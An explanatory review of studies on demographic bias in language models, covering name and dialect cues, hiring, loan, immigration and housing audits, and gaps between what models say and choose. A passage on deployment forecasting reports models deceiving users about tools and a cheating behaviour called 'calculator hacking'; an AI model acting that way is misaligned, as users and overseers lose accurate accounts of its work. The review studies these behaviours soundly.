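Gaddis found 89 audit studies that used names to signal race. Only 17.5% tested how people perceived the names, while 37.5% reused names from Bertrand and Mullainathan or from a list that Levitt and Dubner published in 2005. *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023) provides a public database with ratings of perceived race for 1,000 first names and 21 last names, and ratings of 336 first names on 26 social and personal characteristics. The ratings vary widely even among names of the same race and gender, so two studies of "Black names" may be testing quite different impressions.

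With such ratings, researchers can choose names that people associate strongly with one race but rate similarly on other traits. Lukk took the names for the aid appeals from this database. American ratings may not hold elsewhere, and Ghekiere, Martiniello and colleagues (2025), in *The Perception of Names in Experimental Studies on Ethnic Origin*, validated names separately across European countries. But all these ratings come from people, and a model's associations with the same names may differ.

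### Which question a name test answers

Even if the race and class cues in a name can't be separated, a test can still show whether a model treats people called Jamal worse than people called Greg, which matters to anyone called Jamal whatever the reason. But the test doesn't show whether the model would treat a Black and a White applicant differently if it thought they came from the same class, or how it treats the many Black people whose names don't suggest their race.

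Crabtree and colleagues describe two ways to see the problem. If people assume that Black applicants are poorer and reject them for it, the class signal is part of how racial discrimination works, and adjusting for class would remove some of the effect the researcher wants to measure. If the question is about race alone, the class signal is a flaw. Crossing the two attributes helps to separate them. Suppose a model accepts these percentages of identical applications:

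| | Name suggests higher class | Name suggests lower class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White name | 60% | 57% |
| Black name | 58% | 54% |

White names have a 2.5-point advantage when averaged over class, and higher-class names have a 3.5-point advantage when averaged over race. A study that compared only higher-class White names with lower-class Black names would find a 6-point gap and attribute all of it to race.

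In most recent résumé tests, the models that showed a racial preference favoured Black names. A penalty for names that seem lower-class can't explain that, and might hide part of the preference. But a model that favours applicants who seem disadvantaged could produce the same result without responding to race itself.

### Four cues for the same groups

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested whether different cues for race and gender lead to the same conclusions. Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2 answered 14.8 million prompts in which users asked whether to see a doctor, what salary to request or whether someone had broken the law. The cue was a first name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit label such as "User is a Black male". The researchers chose questions for which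 race and gender should make no difference.

For each question, they measured how much a cue changed the answer compared with no cue, then correlated these changes across questions. Different lists of Black names had nearly identical effects (a correlation of 0.99). The effects of names and explicit labels were fairly similar (0.84). Earlier conversations matched the other cues less closely (about 0.7), and dialect matched them least (about 0.49).

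The figure of 0.99 is less reassuring than it looks, because Black and White names also changed the answers in almost the same way (about 0.99). Both sets of names appeared in a line that presented the name as something the model remembered about the user, so much of the agreement may come from adding that line. Explicit labels appeared in the same kind of line, which could also explain part of their agreement with names. The dialect version rewrote the question instead of adding a line.

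Which group a model favoured also depended on the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of task and model, the model favoured Black users with at least one cue and White users with another, and the difference between the two cues was significant. The same kind of reversal occurred for gender in eight of the nine combinations. A study that used a single cue would have found the opposite direction from most cues in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender.

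These percentages count every change of direction, however small. Names mostly produced ratios close to 1, meaning equal outcomes for Black and White users. Even OLMo 2, which reacted most strongly to dialect, had ratios of 1.04, 1.08 and 0.92 across the three tasks. The study shows that the choice of cue can change a conclusion, but it doesn't show which cue is correct, because the result most cues agree on could still be wrong.

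Tonneau and colleagues also asked the models to guess each user's race, with "unknown" as an option. The table shows how often they answered "Black" when the cue was meant to signal a Black user. The ranges show how this rate varied across different lists of names.

| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 | OLMo 2 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit label | 99.4% | 99.3% | 65.1% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% | 0% |
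| First name | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% | almost never |
| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% | under 2% |

A null result from a name test may therefore mean only that the model did not register the race. But training may also lead a model to avoid guessing a stranger's race, so the low figures don't prove that the names had no effect inside it. When there was no cue, GPT-5.2 usually answered "unknown", while the other two models usually answered "White".

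OLMo 2 never identified a dialect speaker as Black, yet dialect changed its advice. It may have been responding to the form of the language. Dialect lowered the reading level of the prompts, earlier conversations raised it, and reading level predicted the answers in all nine combinations. In GPT-5.2's salary advice, one school grade in reading level was associated with a difference of about $254, and the race that the model inferred was associated with a difference of about $1,239.

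The results concern how well embedded choices measure a preference. The researchers did not ask the models whether race or gender should affect advice, so the results do not show whether the models would deny having a preference.

### Practices instead of names

In *ImplicitBBQ*, Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026) describe a characteristic or practice instead of using names. "Person A prays namaz" replaces "the Muslim", and "Person A has wrinkles" replaces "the old man". They point out that no name reliably signals poverty, that Jean is a woman's name in English but a man's in French, and that Sameer suggests a Hindu in some communities and a Muslim in others.

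The researchers took 140 candidate cues from a database of everyday associations, asked 110 people which group each one suggested, and kept the 60 on which people substantially agreed. No cue for race met that standard, not even blue eyes for White people. The benchmark therefore covers age, gender, region, religion, caste and economic status, but it can't replace names in a test of racial bias.

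Eleven models answered BBQ's ambiguous questions, to which the right answer is "unknown". The eight open models were right 87% of the time on the benchmark's explicit version, which mostly uses group labels, but only 27% of the time with the new cues. Their average bias score rose from 0.05 to 0.31, where 0 means no bias.

The BBQ score depends partly on how often a model guesses. Based on the averages, about 70% of the guesses were stereotyped in both versions, so the sixfold increase comes almost entirely from models guessing more often. GPT-5-mini's bias score fell slightly, from 0.12 to 0.09, even though its accuracy fell from 89% to 42%.

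Models may guess more because the new cues look like evidence. If one person has wrinkles and the other has smooth skin, there is some reason to guess that the wrinkled person has trouble remembering things. Being homeless, the cue for poverty, is itself a hardship and has its own stereotypes. Praying five times a day suggests that a person is devout, which the word "Muslim" alone does not. Vedula and colleagues removed questions in which a cue directly affected the answer, such as who walks faster when a cue described how someone walked. They also acknowledge that some cues signal two things, as a burka signals both religion and gender.

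In a control, the cues were irrelevant facts, such as having a blue pen. The open models then answered "unknown" at least 93% of the time, so the new format alone does not explain the guessing. But a blue pen suggests nothing about a person's character, so a better control would use details that do, without signalling a group, such as keeping a diary or owning a motorbike.

### Howard and Morehouse against Georgetown and Emory

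Karvonen and Marks used colleges to test whether removing names from résumés is enough to prevent bias. They added one line to each anonymous résumé, stating that the applicant was an active member of a college's "Alumni Tech Network". Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, signalled a Black applicant, and Georgetown and Emory signalled a White one. Howard and Georgetown are both in Washington, and Morehouse and Emory are both in Atlanta, so location was roughly the same within each pair.

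The models favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse when the prompt included Meta's company details. The racial gaps reached 7.6 percentage points across this test and another with a strict hiring quota.

Karvonen and Marks chose colleges of roughly comparable standing but acknowledge that the names may also signal prestige or academic focus. Prestige probably doesn't explain the direction of the result, since Georgetown and Emory are more selective and usually rank higher. Morehouse admits only men, while Emory is mixed, but this difference probably also works against Morehouse, because the models in this study generally favoured women. A model could still favour Howard or Morehouse because of some other association, such as overcoming disadvantage, and four colleges are too few to average out such differences.

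The researchers consider their internal edit, which moves a model's internal state to the midpoint between the groups, the strongest evidence that race was responsible. They had found the race direction by using a different set of prompts, which signalled race through names or explicit statements. This formula gives the edited state v′:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the internal state, u is the race direction with length 1, and v·u is the state's position along that direction. The midpoint between the two groups' average positions is b, so if the Black average is 4 and the White average is −2, b is 1. The edit then moves a Howard résumé at 3 and a Georgetown résumé at −1 both to 1, and leaves the rest of each state unchanged. It also did this for gender, and afterward the gap between the colleges was considerably smaller.

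An effect of prestige alone should have survived the edit, because the researchers did not use colleges to find the direction. The experiment is therefore good evidence that colleges and the earlier racial cues influence the models through something they share, but weaker evidence that this shared factor is race alone. If a model, like the people in the surveys, associates Black names with a lower social class, the race direction may include class as well, and the edit would remove both. Comparing two historically White colleges of different prestige would help test this, because if the edit also removed the gap between them, it would be affecting more than race.

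### Checks that help

Using many names per group prevents one odd name from determining the result. Vohra and Ravikiran used the same 40 first-and-last-name pairs as Lukk, five for each combination of race and gender, and repeated their analysis leaving out one pair at a time. None of the main differences changed by more than 0.02. But adding names cannot remove an association that most names in a group share, such as lower perceived class.

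Measuring how people perceive each name can reveal such associations, and asking the model what it infers from a name can show whether it detected the intended signal. Tonneau and colleagues recommend checking what a cue signals to the model before drawing conclusions about race. Vohra and Ravikiran did not do this, and they acknowledge that their effects may be weak because the models barely detected race from the names. A model's answer is imperfect evidence, though, as OLMo 2's response to dialect shows.

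Full crossing means giving every name to every application, as Vohra and Ravikiran did in their main experiment. A gap between groups then can't be due to one group having better applications. When crossing was incomplete, differences in application quality created a false effect of wording. But even full crossing doesn't separate the different things a name can signal.

A placebo attribute is a difference that should not matter. Vohra and Ravikiran divided names of the same race and gender into arbitrary groups to estimate how large a gap chance and the test format could produce. A real effect should exceed that gap. Testing whether class explains a racial gap would require placebo names that differ in class but not in race, as DaQuan and Jabari do in the birth records.

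Researchers can plant a disparity to test whether their analysis finds it. When Vohra and Ravikiran added a disparity of 0.50 to the models' rankings, they recovered 0.48, but they could not distinguish the two smallest disparities they added from zero. They altered the rankings after the models had produced them, so this tested the statistics but not whether the models picked up the cue. To test both, researchers could tell a model to slightly favour applicants with Black names and see whether the analysis detects the preference. If it doesn't, either the model can't recognise the names or the test is too insensitive to measure the effect.

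## Which attributes show the widest gap

An attribute can change a model's decisions a great deal without producing any gap. In Lukk's aid experiment, the reason a person needed help mattered far more than race or gender. One tenant couldn't pay the rent after a layoff, another had quit in the hope of finding better work, and a third had lost a job by missing shifts because of drinking. Across the fourteen models, people whose trouble had an outside cause got $469 more on average than people whose own choice had caused it. People in that second group got $691 more than people with a stigmatised cause such as drinking. Adding that the person had taken a step to put things right, such as starting treatment, increased the aid by $795.

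In the disguised tests, by comparison, the average difference was only $121 for race and $102 for gender. Even those figures are inflated, because they average the size of each difference regardless of who gained.

The models probably wouldn't deny that the cause matters. They divided the money unequally even when the cause was the only difference between the appeals, and their order of priority matches the one that surveys find in people. Lukk didn't ask them, but if a model says that the laid-off tenant has a better claim than the one who quit, its answer and its choices agree. The gap is what remains of the effect after subtracting the part that the model endorses:

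gap = effect on choices − effect that the direct answer endorses

If a model says gender is irrelevant but gives women $100 more, the gap is $100. If it gives the laid-off tenant $469 more and says $400 more would be right, the gap is $69. Researchers rarely ask models what amount would be right, so most studies can show the direction of a gap but not its size.

### Nine attributes in immigration decisions

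In *Digital Gatekeepers*, Mao and Zhao (2025) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play a US immigration officer and choose between two invented applicants in 10,000 pairs. The applicants varied at random in nine attributes, including gender, English, country of origin, profession and job plans. The design copied a 2015 survey experiment on Americans, so the models' choices can be compared with people's. In separate chats, the researchers asked the models to rank the attributes and explain the ranking.

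A regression gave each feature a coefficient β. If two applicants differ only in that feature, the probability of choosing the one who has it is 1 / (1 + e^−β). GPT-4's β for being male was −0.52, so GPT-4 would choose a man over an otherwise identical woman 37% of the time. The table applies this formula to some of the paper's other coefficients.

| Choice, all else equal | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Position in the interviews |
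| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Woman over man | 53% | 58% | 63% | Gender should not matter |
| Fluent over broken English | 58% | 91% | 87% | Fluency counts |
| Job contract over a plan to look for work | 65% | 91% | 99% | Job plans are important |
| Doctor over janitor | 68% | 88% | 94% | Specialised professions are preferable |
| Iraqi over Indian | 35% | 48% | 59% | Iraqis may need extra security checks |

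Gender shows the clearest gap. GPT-3.5 favoured women, although it wrote that "gender should not influence immigration decisions" and that choosing on that basis would be discrimination. English skills, job plans and profession had much larger effects than gender, but the models openly defended using all three.

For nationality, by contrast, the models expressed some biases that their choices didn't show. GPT-4 said that applicants from Iraq, Sudan and Somalia might need additional scrutiny, but it chose Iraqi and Sudanese applicants significantly more often than Indian ones. Both models also spoke less favourably of Poland than of Germany, but GPT-4 chose Poles at least as readily as Germans. Mao and Zhao conclude from the interviews that the models are biased about nationality. The choices don't support this for Iraq or Poland, and asking a model to rank countries may lead it to make distinctions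 it wouldn't otherwise make.

The interviews produced explanations instead of amounts, so even this study can't rank the nine gaps by size. Both models are also several generations old.

### Two researchers and one article

AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026), in *Need or Reputation?*, studied nationality with five models that played a professor answering emails. In a pilot, each email came from one person who wanted a paywalled article, a dataset or the professor's CV. Every model approved every request, whatever the person's country. In the main study, the model had to choose which of two people to help, and the two differed only in their country. One came from one of 32 countries in the Global North and the other from one of 80 in the Global South, a loose grouping of mostly poorer countries that also includes Qatar and Singapore. Each pair appeared in both orders, with three resources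 and four academic ranks, and the five models received 307,200 prompts in total.

Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the Southern requester 87% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 81% and GPT-4o 75%. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3n, chose the Southern requester only 30% and 15% of the time.

The three large models responded mainly to poverty. If the Southern country was ten times richer, the odds of choosing its researcher fell by about 90%. When the countries were equally rich, the estimated chance of choosing the Southern researcher was 60% for Gemini, 48% for Claude and 35% for GPT-4o. The models' explanations mentioned scarce resources and fair access, so much of this effect is not hidden. The prompt encouraged such reasons by telling the models to analyse both people and avoid an arbitrary choice. The small models preferred the North even when incomes were equal.

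AlDahoul and colleagues never asked separately whether nationality should matter, but Claude sometimes gave an answer anyway. It declined to choose in 3.3% of prompts, typically on the grounds that a choice based only on nationality would be discriminatory, and made such a choice in the rest. It declined in 5.7% of prompts that listed the Northern requester first and in 1.0% of those that listed the Southern one first, although the order of the names shouldn't affect that objection.

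### Age, gender and religion in loans

The largest age effect comes from *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans* (Lerman and Dover, 2025). Five models judged descriptions of a manager, a borrower, the founder of a charity, a trip guide and a babysitter. The descriptions varied the person's competence, kindness and honesty, as well as age (20, 40 or 60), gender and religion. Each model judged each of the 144 descriptions 12 times per scenario, for 43,200 runs in total, and about 1,000 people judged a subset of them.

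In the loan scenario, GPT-5 recommended $23,155 more for a 60-year-old than for a 20-year-old, the same increase as for 1.4 extra points of competence on a five-point scale. It also recommended $5,415 more for men than for women, and $6,156 less for Muslims than for Christians. All five models favoured older and male borrowers, but only GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini recommended significantly smaller loans for Muslims. GPT-5 also recommended donating $113 more when the charity's founder was Muslim, so its loan result doesn't indicate a general bias against Muslims. When the models judged the manager, these attributes made almost no difference.

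Lerman and Dover conclude that the models were more biased than people, whose loans showed no significant demographic effect. But only about 200 people judged borrowers, once each, and their answers varied widely. They lent women an estimated $4,270 more than men, which is not much smaller than GPT-5's difference in favour of men. Age supports the conclusion better, because people lent older borrowers slightly less, if anything.

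The researchers asked models to rate each person but did not ask whether age, gender or religion should affect a loan. A model might defend the age difference by saying that older founders have more experience. The age effect would then resemble the effect of cause in the aid experiment, and might involve no gap.

### What the models say about managers and older workers

*BiasLab* provides direct answers about gender and age, though its scores are easy to misread. The study presented ten models with opposite claims in twelve languages, such as that male managers tend to be more effective than female ones, and the reverse. Answers ran from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and the overall score was

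score = ½ × (M − F)

where M is agreement with the claim that favours men and F is agreement with the one that favours women. GPT-5.2 had an M of −2.00 and an F of −0.98, for a score of −0.51. The paper calls this a preference for female managers, but GPT-5.2 disagreed with both claims and merely rejected the one about men more firmly. Eight other models did the same. The confusion seems to come from the paper's tables, which print the second figure with its sign reversed.

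The age results have the same problem. GPT-5.2 scored −1.47 on the claim that organisations benefit more from hiring younger workers and −0.91 on the same claim about older workers. Only Llama 4 Maverick agreed that older workers were the better choice.

Most of these models therefore deny that either sex makes better managers, which is close to the denial the résumé studies assumed. This makes the preference for female applicants look more like a gap than *BiasLab*'s own summary does. But a model could reject both claims, which concern only average effectiveness, and still openly favour women when hiring, for example to balance a workforce.

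*BiasLab* also found that all ten models leaned towards the view that candidates with an employment gap do the job as well as others. GPT-5.2 averaged 1.78 out of 2. An easy way to test whether the models act on this view would be to give them résumés that differ only in a missing year.

### The evidence for each attribute

The table combines these results with the earlier ones on hiring, mortgages, dialect and medical care.

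| Attribute | Direct answer | Embedded choice | Evidence of a gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race | Favourable about Black people; race plays no part in loans | For Black applicants in most recent hiring tests, against them in older mortgage and dialect tests | Moderate, mostly from older models |
| Gender | Neither sex manages better; gender should not matter | For women in hiring and immigration, for men in loan amounts | Moderate, mostly from older models |
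| Nationality | Minor, though some countries call for extra checks | Large models favour poorer countries | Weak, with mismatches in both directions |
| Age | Neither older nor younger workers are better | For older borrowers, against older managers in workshop assignments | Weak, from different models and questions |
| Language ability | Openly relevant to immigration | Strongly for fluent speakers | No sign of a gap in immigration |
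| Disability | Unknown | Slightly against disabled applicants on average | None, though the effect on choices is well supported |
| Religion | Unknown | No consistent direction | None |
| Class | Unknown, though models openly prefer skilled professions | More scans for richer patients, mixed results elsewhere | None |
| Political affiliation | Left-leaning on policies; unknown for people | Few tests of decisions about people | None |

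These studies are not enough to rank the attributes by the size of the gap. For disability, age, religion and political ideology, the last four attributes in the table, none of the studies both asked a model about the attribute directly and tested its decisions on it. Many audits leave these attributes out. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) could not test them because it used real candidates who had reported only their gender and race.

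The evidence is strongest for race and gender, partly because researchers study them most. Even the gaps for these two aren't comparable, because the models judged one person at a time in the mortgage experiment and had to choose between two people in the immigration test.

### Training on speech and training on decisions

Gaps may be widest where training has changed how models talk about a group but not how they decide about its members. Hofmann and colleagues found a contrast between stated race and dialect that fits this hypothesis well, if training dealt mainly with statements about Black people.

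The hypothesis also predicts little or no gap where training has addressed neither. Language ability and German dialects both fit this prediction, since models openly preferred fluent English and were openly biased against dialect speakers. Bui and colleagues found that models associated dialect speakers with unfriendliness, although Germans tend to consider them friendly.

A gap can exist even for an attribute that models openly value. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) compared résumés that differed only in the line listing languages, for 98 jobs that didn't explicitly require a language. The version with a language associated with Chinese applicants won most often in all four models. A model might openly credit the language as a skill while also responding to the ethnicity it suggests.

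The gap is harder to predict for disability. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* examined safety training data and found that conversations about how people perceive or treat a group were 22% less common for disability than for gender, and 33% less common than for race. If that is too little training to change what models say, they should admit to the small penalty they impose on disabled applicants. But the data still includes some of these conversations, so models may well deny the penalty. The study didn't test which they do.

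The researchers also note that equal treatment is a less complete standard for disability, because US law requires employers to make reasonable accommodations. A model might therefore mention disability as relevant without intending to penalise it. They suggest, but did not test, that class and language variety could be similarly neglected in training.

In hiring decisions, tuning strengthened the preference for women and Black candidates, though the increase was much smaller relative to the weight models gave to experience. This fits poorly with the hypothesis that training changed only what models say, since tuned models would then choose much as their base versions do. A gap can therefore also arise because training pushed decisions too far, while the model still says it treats everyone alike.

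Nobody has yet counted how many training conversations discuss a group and how many make a decision about one of its members, but Olmo 3's public training data would allow it. Researchers could then ask Olmo 3 how much each attribute should matter, give it matched pairs that differ only in that attribute, and check whether the counts predict the gap between what it says and what it chooses.

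## How well test decisions predict the behaviour of models in use

Most of these experiments used vignettes, short descriptions of invented cases with nothing real at stake. A company that uses a model for hiring or lending builds a system around it, and each part of the system could make the effect of a name larger or smaller.

| Part of the system | How it could enlarge an effect | How it could shrink it |
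| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | Company details can bring out a preference, as in Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests | Precise criteria leave the model less to judge |
| Tools | A web search can reveal more about a person's group | A fixed rule or calculator can settle the question |
| Retrieved records | Past decisions can give the model a biased pattern to copy | Verified facts, such as a repayment history, leave less to guess |
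| Threshold | A strict quota makes more cases close | A lenient one lets nearly everyone through |
| Repeated calls | The same lean can act at every stage of selection | Asking again in reverse order cancels the advantage of being listed first |
| Human review | Reviewers may follow the model | Reviewers may overrule it |

The rows on tools and retrieved records are conjecture, because the main hiring and lending experiments gave the models neither.

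### Artificial tests and realistic tasks

*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of realistic tasks with "trick tests", which researchers design to draw out bias. In one trick test, a model read sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" and had to say who "he" was. In the other, it continued phrases such as "accountant is", and the researchers compared the probabilities of male and female words. The realistic tasks were to write a bedtime story about a child who grows up to do a certain job, a profile of a software user, and a reading exercise for people learning English. Seven models from the Llama 2 and Flan-PaLM families did all five tasks for the same occupations. The researchers did not ask the models for their views on gender.

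In the trick tests, Llama 2 13B was the least biased of the three Llama models on all three measures: how closely the results followed stereotypes, how far they were from an even split, and how far they leaned towards men. The three realistic tasks gave nine comparisons on these measures, and Llama 2 13B was the least biased in only two. Picking one of the three models at random would have identified the least biased model in three of the nine on average.

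Nine comparisons are too few to distinguish a weak relationship from none. Results from the realistic tasks also hardly agreed with one another. For example, testing models on bedtime stories would have been a poor way to predict what they did in reading exercises. Trick tests may therefore be no worse than any other single task at predicting what a model does elsewhere.

A test can also be realistic in some respects and artificial in others. *HALF* (2025) uses real job advertisements and anonymised résumés from a recruitment site, but it adds an opening phrase that few applicants would write, such as "Arab female software engineer", to signal the applicant's group.

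*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) checks its tests against real use, which was possible because the researchers work at OpenAI. They took real ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and counted misbehaviour such as deceiving the user about tools. They compared these forecasts with forecasts from OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release. The replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the challenging prompts in 7.

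The replays predicted exact rates less well. For GPT-5.4, they did no better on average than assuming no change from the previous model. The worst forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for a form of cheating called "calculator hacking", when the actual rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the replay and the real system, including its tools.

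The study did not measure unequal treatment of groups, and it left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and traffic from other companies' software, which would include most automated résumé screening. The study is still a reason to be cautious about bias tests, because researchers also choose those tests for being able to provoke a particular failure.

### Names in real ChatGPT conversations

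Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), also at OpenAI, studied how ChatGPT treats its users in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*. They took the opening messages of real conversations and had six models answer them for users with different names. GPT-4o then compared the replies for a man's name and a woman's name and judged whether the difference reinforced a harmful stereotype. To correct for chance variation in the replies, they subtracted the cases in which the difference ran against the stereotype.

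In one example, a user asked ChatGPT for 5 project ideas for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT's choice between the two meanings varied with the user's name. The difference disappeared when the researchers changed "5" to "some".

Across a random sample of English conversations, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. The rate was highest for open-ended requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate exceeded 2% when it was asked for a story, while the newer models stayed below 1% on every task. The quality of the replies did not differ significantly by gender or race.

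These rates are far lower than one would expect from most of the vignette experiments, partly because many requests leave no room for a stereotype to affect the reply. A user who asks for 44 divided by 4 should get 11 whatever their name is. But in a product with hundreds of millions of users, a rate of one pair of replies in a thousand would still mean a large number of affected replies.

The rate was about twice as high when ChatGPT had stored the name in its memory as when the name was in the user's written instructions. The results for race are less certain because GPT-4o's judgements agreed less well with people's. The correlation was 0.86 for gender, 0.67 for comparisons of Black and White names, and 0.34 for comparisons of Hispanic and White names.

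Eloundou and colleagues found that reinforcement learning reduced stereotypes to between a third and a twelfth of their earlier level in the models and tasks they checked. In Wang and colleagues' hiring tests, tuning increased bias, and a rater could not detect it from any single decision. Eloundou and colleagues did not ask the models whether a user's name should matter, and their study provides little evidence about decisions about people other than the user. OpenAI's rules prohibit some high-stakes automated decisions of that kind.

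OpenAI has since turned the study into a routine test with more than 600 prompts, which it chose because they produced a lot of bias in GPT-4o mini. The company considers them about ten times harder than ordinary requests, so it divides the score by ten to estimate the bias in normal use. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as GPT-5.1 on this test, with no clear difference from GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4.

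Dividing by ten assumes that the same prompts are ten times harder for every model. A newer model might have learned to handle those prompts and still show bias on others. The test's prompts also resemble the challenging ones that predicted changes poorly in Williams and colleagues' study. Replaying ordinary conversations under different names, as the original study did, would avoid both problems.

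### Recommending a neighbourhood

*The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (Samad, Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested home-buying advice, which people can now get from chatbots connected to property listings. US law forbids estate agents from steering buyers towards particular areas because of their race. The researchers asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, to recommend five postal districts in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles or New York. The prompts described the buyer as Black, Hispanic or White, or did not state a race. Some gave no other details about the buyer, while others added what the buyer wanted, such as a family home in a safe area.

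Adding these wishes typically increased the number of models that steered buyers. In Chicago, GPT-4o and Claude sent Black families to mostly Black districts on the South Side, many of which had high poverty or unemployment. They sent other families with the same wishes mainly to the North Side. Models usually did not steer buyers who mentioned only budget and commuting distance, except in Houston. This suggests that vague wishes such as "safety" and "community" leave a model more room to guess what a person of a given race would like.

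The evidence is weaker for White buyers. Samad and colleagues measured whether models recommended districts with more residents of the buyer's own race. A model that recommended mostly White districts to everyone would appear to steer White buyers even if it ignored the buyer's race. The comparison between Black and other families in Chicago doesn't have this problem.

The results also varied by city. In Houston, adding preferences reversed the usual steering of Black buyers towards Black districts. Asking the model to work out the buyer's priorities before answering often weakened the steering of Black buyers, but had mixed effects for the other groups. The prompts stated race openly, and the models are now old and had no internet access, so a service with live listings could behave differently. The researchers did not ask the models whether race should affect their advice.

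### Hiring products

Audits of working products are rarer. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) describes one by Kassir and others, covering about 400,000 candidates whom 26 employers assessed with a commercial platform. Black candidates passed at 0.93 times the rate of White candidates, and women at 0.98 times the rate of men. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The researchers have ties to the platform, which uses purpose-built models rather than general chatbots. The ratios also compare different people rather than matched pairs.

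In another audit, Rhea and others tested two products that predict personality from application materials. The scores changed substantially with details such as the résumé's file format. Pasting a vignette into a chat window would not reveal this problem.

*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* compared general language models with a proprietary hiring model. According to Webster, the hiring model was more accurate and fairer. For lending, the closest evidence is still Bowen and colleagues' comparison with real lenders, who had not used the model's recommendations.

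### When a model can't tell candidates apart

A model can treat groups equally because it barely distinguishes between candidates. Webster tested this in 2025 with the free versions of eight AI services. Each model scored three invented résumés from 1 to 100, with each résumé shown under 18 names and with no name. It then scored the nameless résumés for the wrong jobs. The table compares two of the models. Its last row gives the largest difference in average score between any two of six groups defined by race and gender.

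| | GPT-4o | Grok 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human-resources résumé for a human-resources job | 83 | 92 |
| Fraud-prevention résumé for the same job | 61 | 92 |
| Finance résumé for the same job | 24 | 89 |
| Largest difference between groups, human-resources résumé | 1.9 | 0.0 |

Grok 3 scored the groups equally in the last row, but it also gave almost the same score to someone from the wrong profession. An employer could not use it to choose a human-resources manager, so its equal scores are no reason to prefer it. GPT-4o told the résumés apart and kept the groups within two points of each other, so a model can treat names almost equally without ignoring qualifications.

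Grok's scores partly reflected quality. They differed significantly between the three résumés when it scored each for its intended job. On the weakest résumé, every group also scored lower than the nameless version, by up to 4.8 points. Grok's main failure was not accounting for whether the experience suited the job.

Webster also wrote a résumé for a service worker who had no financial experience but had done things like overhear conversations about working capital. Some models gave it a much higher score because of the financial terms. A fairness test should therefore include candidates who ought to fail and report whether they did.

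Webster asked the models which race and gender each name suggested, and they gave the intended answers. Webster did not ask them whether race or gender should affect a score.

### Three points in 100,000 applications

Suppose 100,000 people apply for jobs, half from group A and half from group B, and the two groups are equally qualified. A model passes 51.5% of group A and 48.5% of group B. With this 3-point difference, 1,500 fewer people pass from group B than from group A.

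If the employer accepts only the top 1%, the difference can't still be 3 points. Even if every successful applicant came from group A, the rates would be 2% and 0%. What can stay the same is the model's lean in scoring. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve of equal width, the pass rates are

group A: 1 − Φ(t − d/2)  and  group B: 1 − Φ(t + d/2)

where t is the pass mark, d is the difference between the groups' average scores, both in standard deviations, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. Pass rates of 51.5% and 48.5% correspond to a d of 0.075. Raising t until only 1% pass gives the second row.

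| Share accepted | From group A | From group B | Difference | B's rate as a share of A's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 25,750 | 24,250 | 1,500 | 94% |
| 1% | 550 | 450 | 100 | 82% |

The strict threshold affects fewer people but makes the outcome more unequal, bringing the ratio close to the regulators' warning level of 0.8. An auditor who looked only at the gap in percentage points would see it fall from 3 to 0.2 and might conclude that the problem had almost gone.

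The calculation assumes that the lean affects strong and weak applicants equally. If the name matters only in borderline cases, the result depends on how many applicants are close to the pass mark. Repeated screening can have a similar effect to a strict threshold. If three stages each passed group B at 94% of group A's rate, group B's overall pass rate would be about 83% of group A's.

### People who follow a biased model

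Many employers rely on human reviewers to catch unfair recommendations. The University of Washington (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this safeguard in *No Thoughts Just AI* by having 528 people screen applicants with help from a simulated AI. Participants saw two white men, two men who were Asian, Black or Hispanic, and a fifth, unqualified candidate included to disguise the study's purpose.

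People chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates when they had no AI advice or neutral advice. When the advice was moderately biased, they leaned towards whichever group it favoured. When it was severely biased, they chose the AI's preferred candidates about 90% of the time, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*.

Participants who followed the advice were not necessarily careless. If the four qualified men seemed equally good, the advice may have been the only reason to prefer one of them. The participants were also not filling real jobs. Because the researchers set the amount of bias, the result shows how people respond to biased advice but does not measure how biased real advice is.

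It still undermines the assumption that a reviewer will correct a model, because the participants had shown no racial preference of their own. A small lean is also harder to notice than a severe one. A recruiter who sees 40 recommendations can't detect a 3-point difference because the sample is too small. Writing for Brookings, the researchers argue that rules requiring human review don't solve the problem.

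### What requires logs or a field trial

A vignette can show that changing a name changes a model's decision under a particular prompt, which real records rarely can because the people in them differ in many ways at once. But a vignette can't show how often such prompts occur, how many people the decision affects or whether a reviewer reverses it. When Gao and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 Turbo with large US firms, for example, the firms' figure came from employers' responses to applications, while the model's came from one-word answers that nobody acted on.

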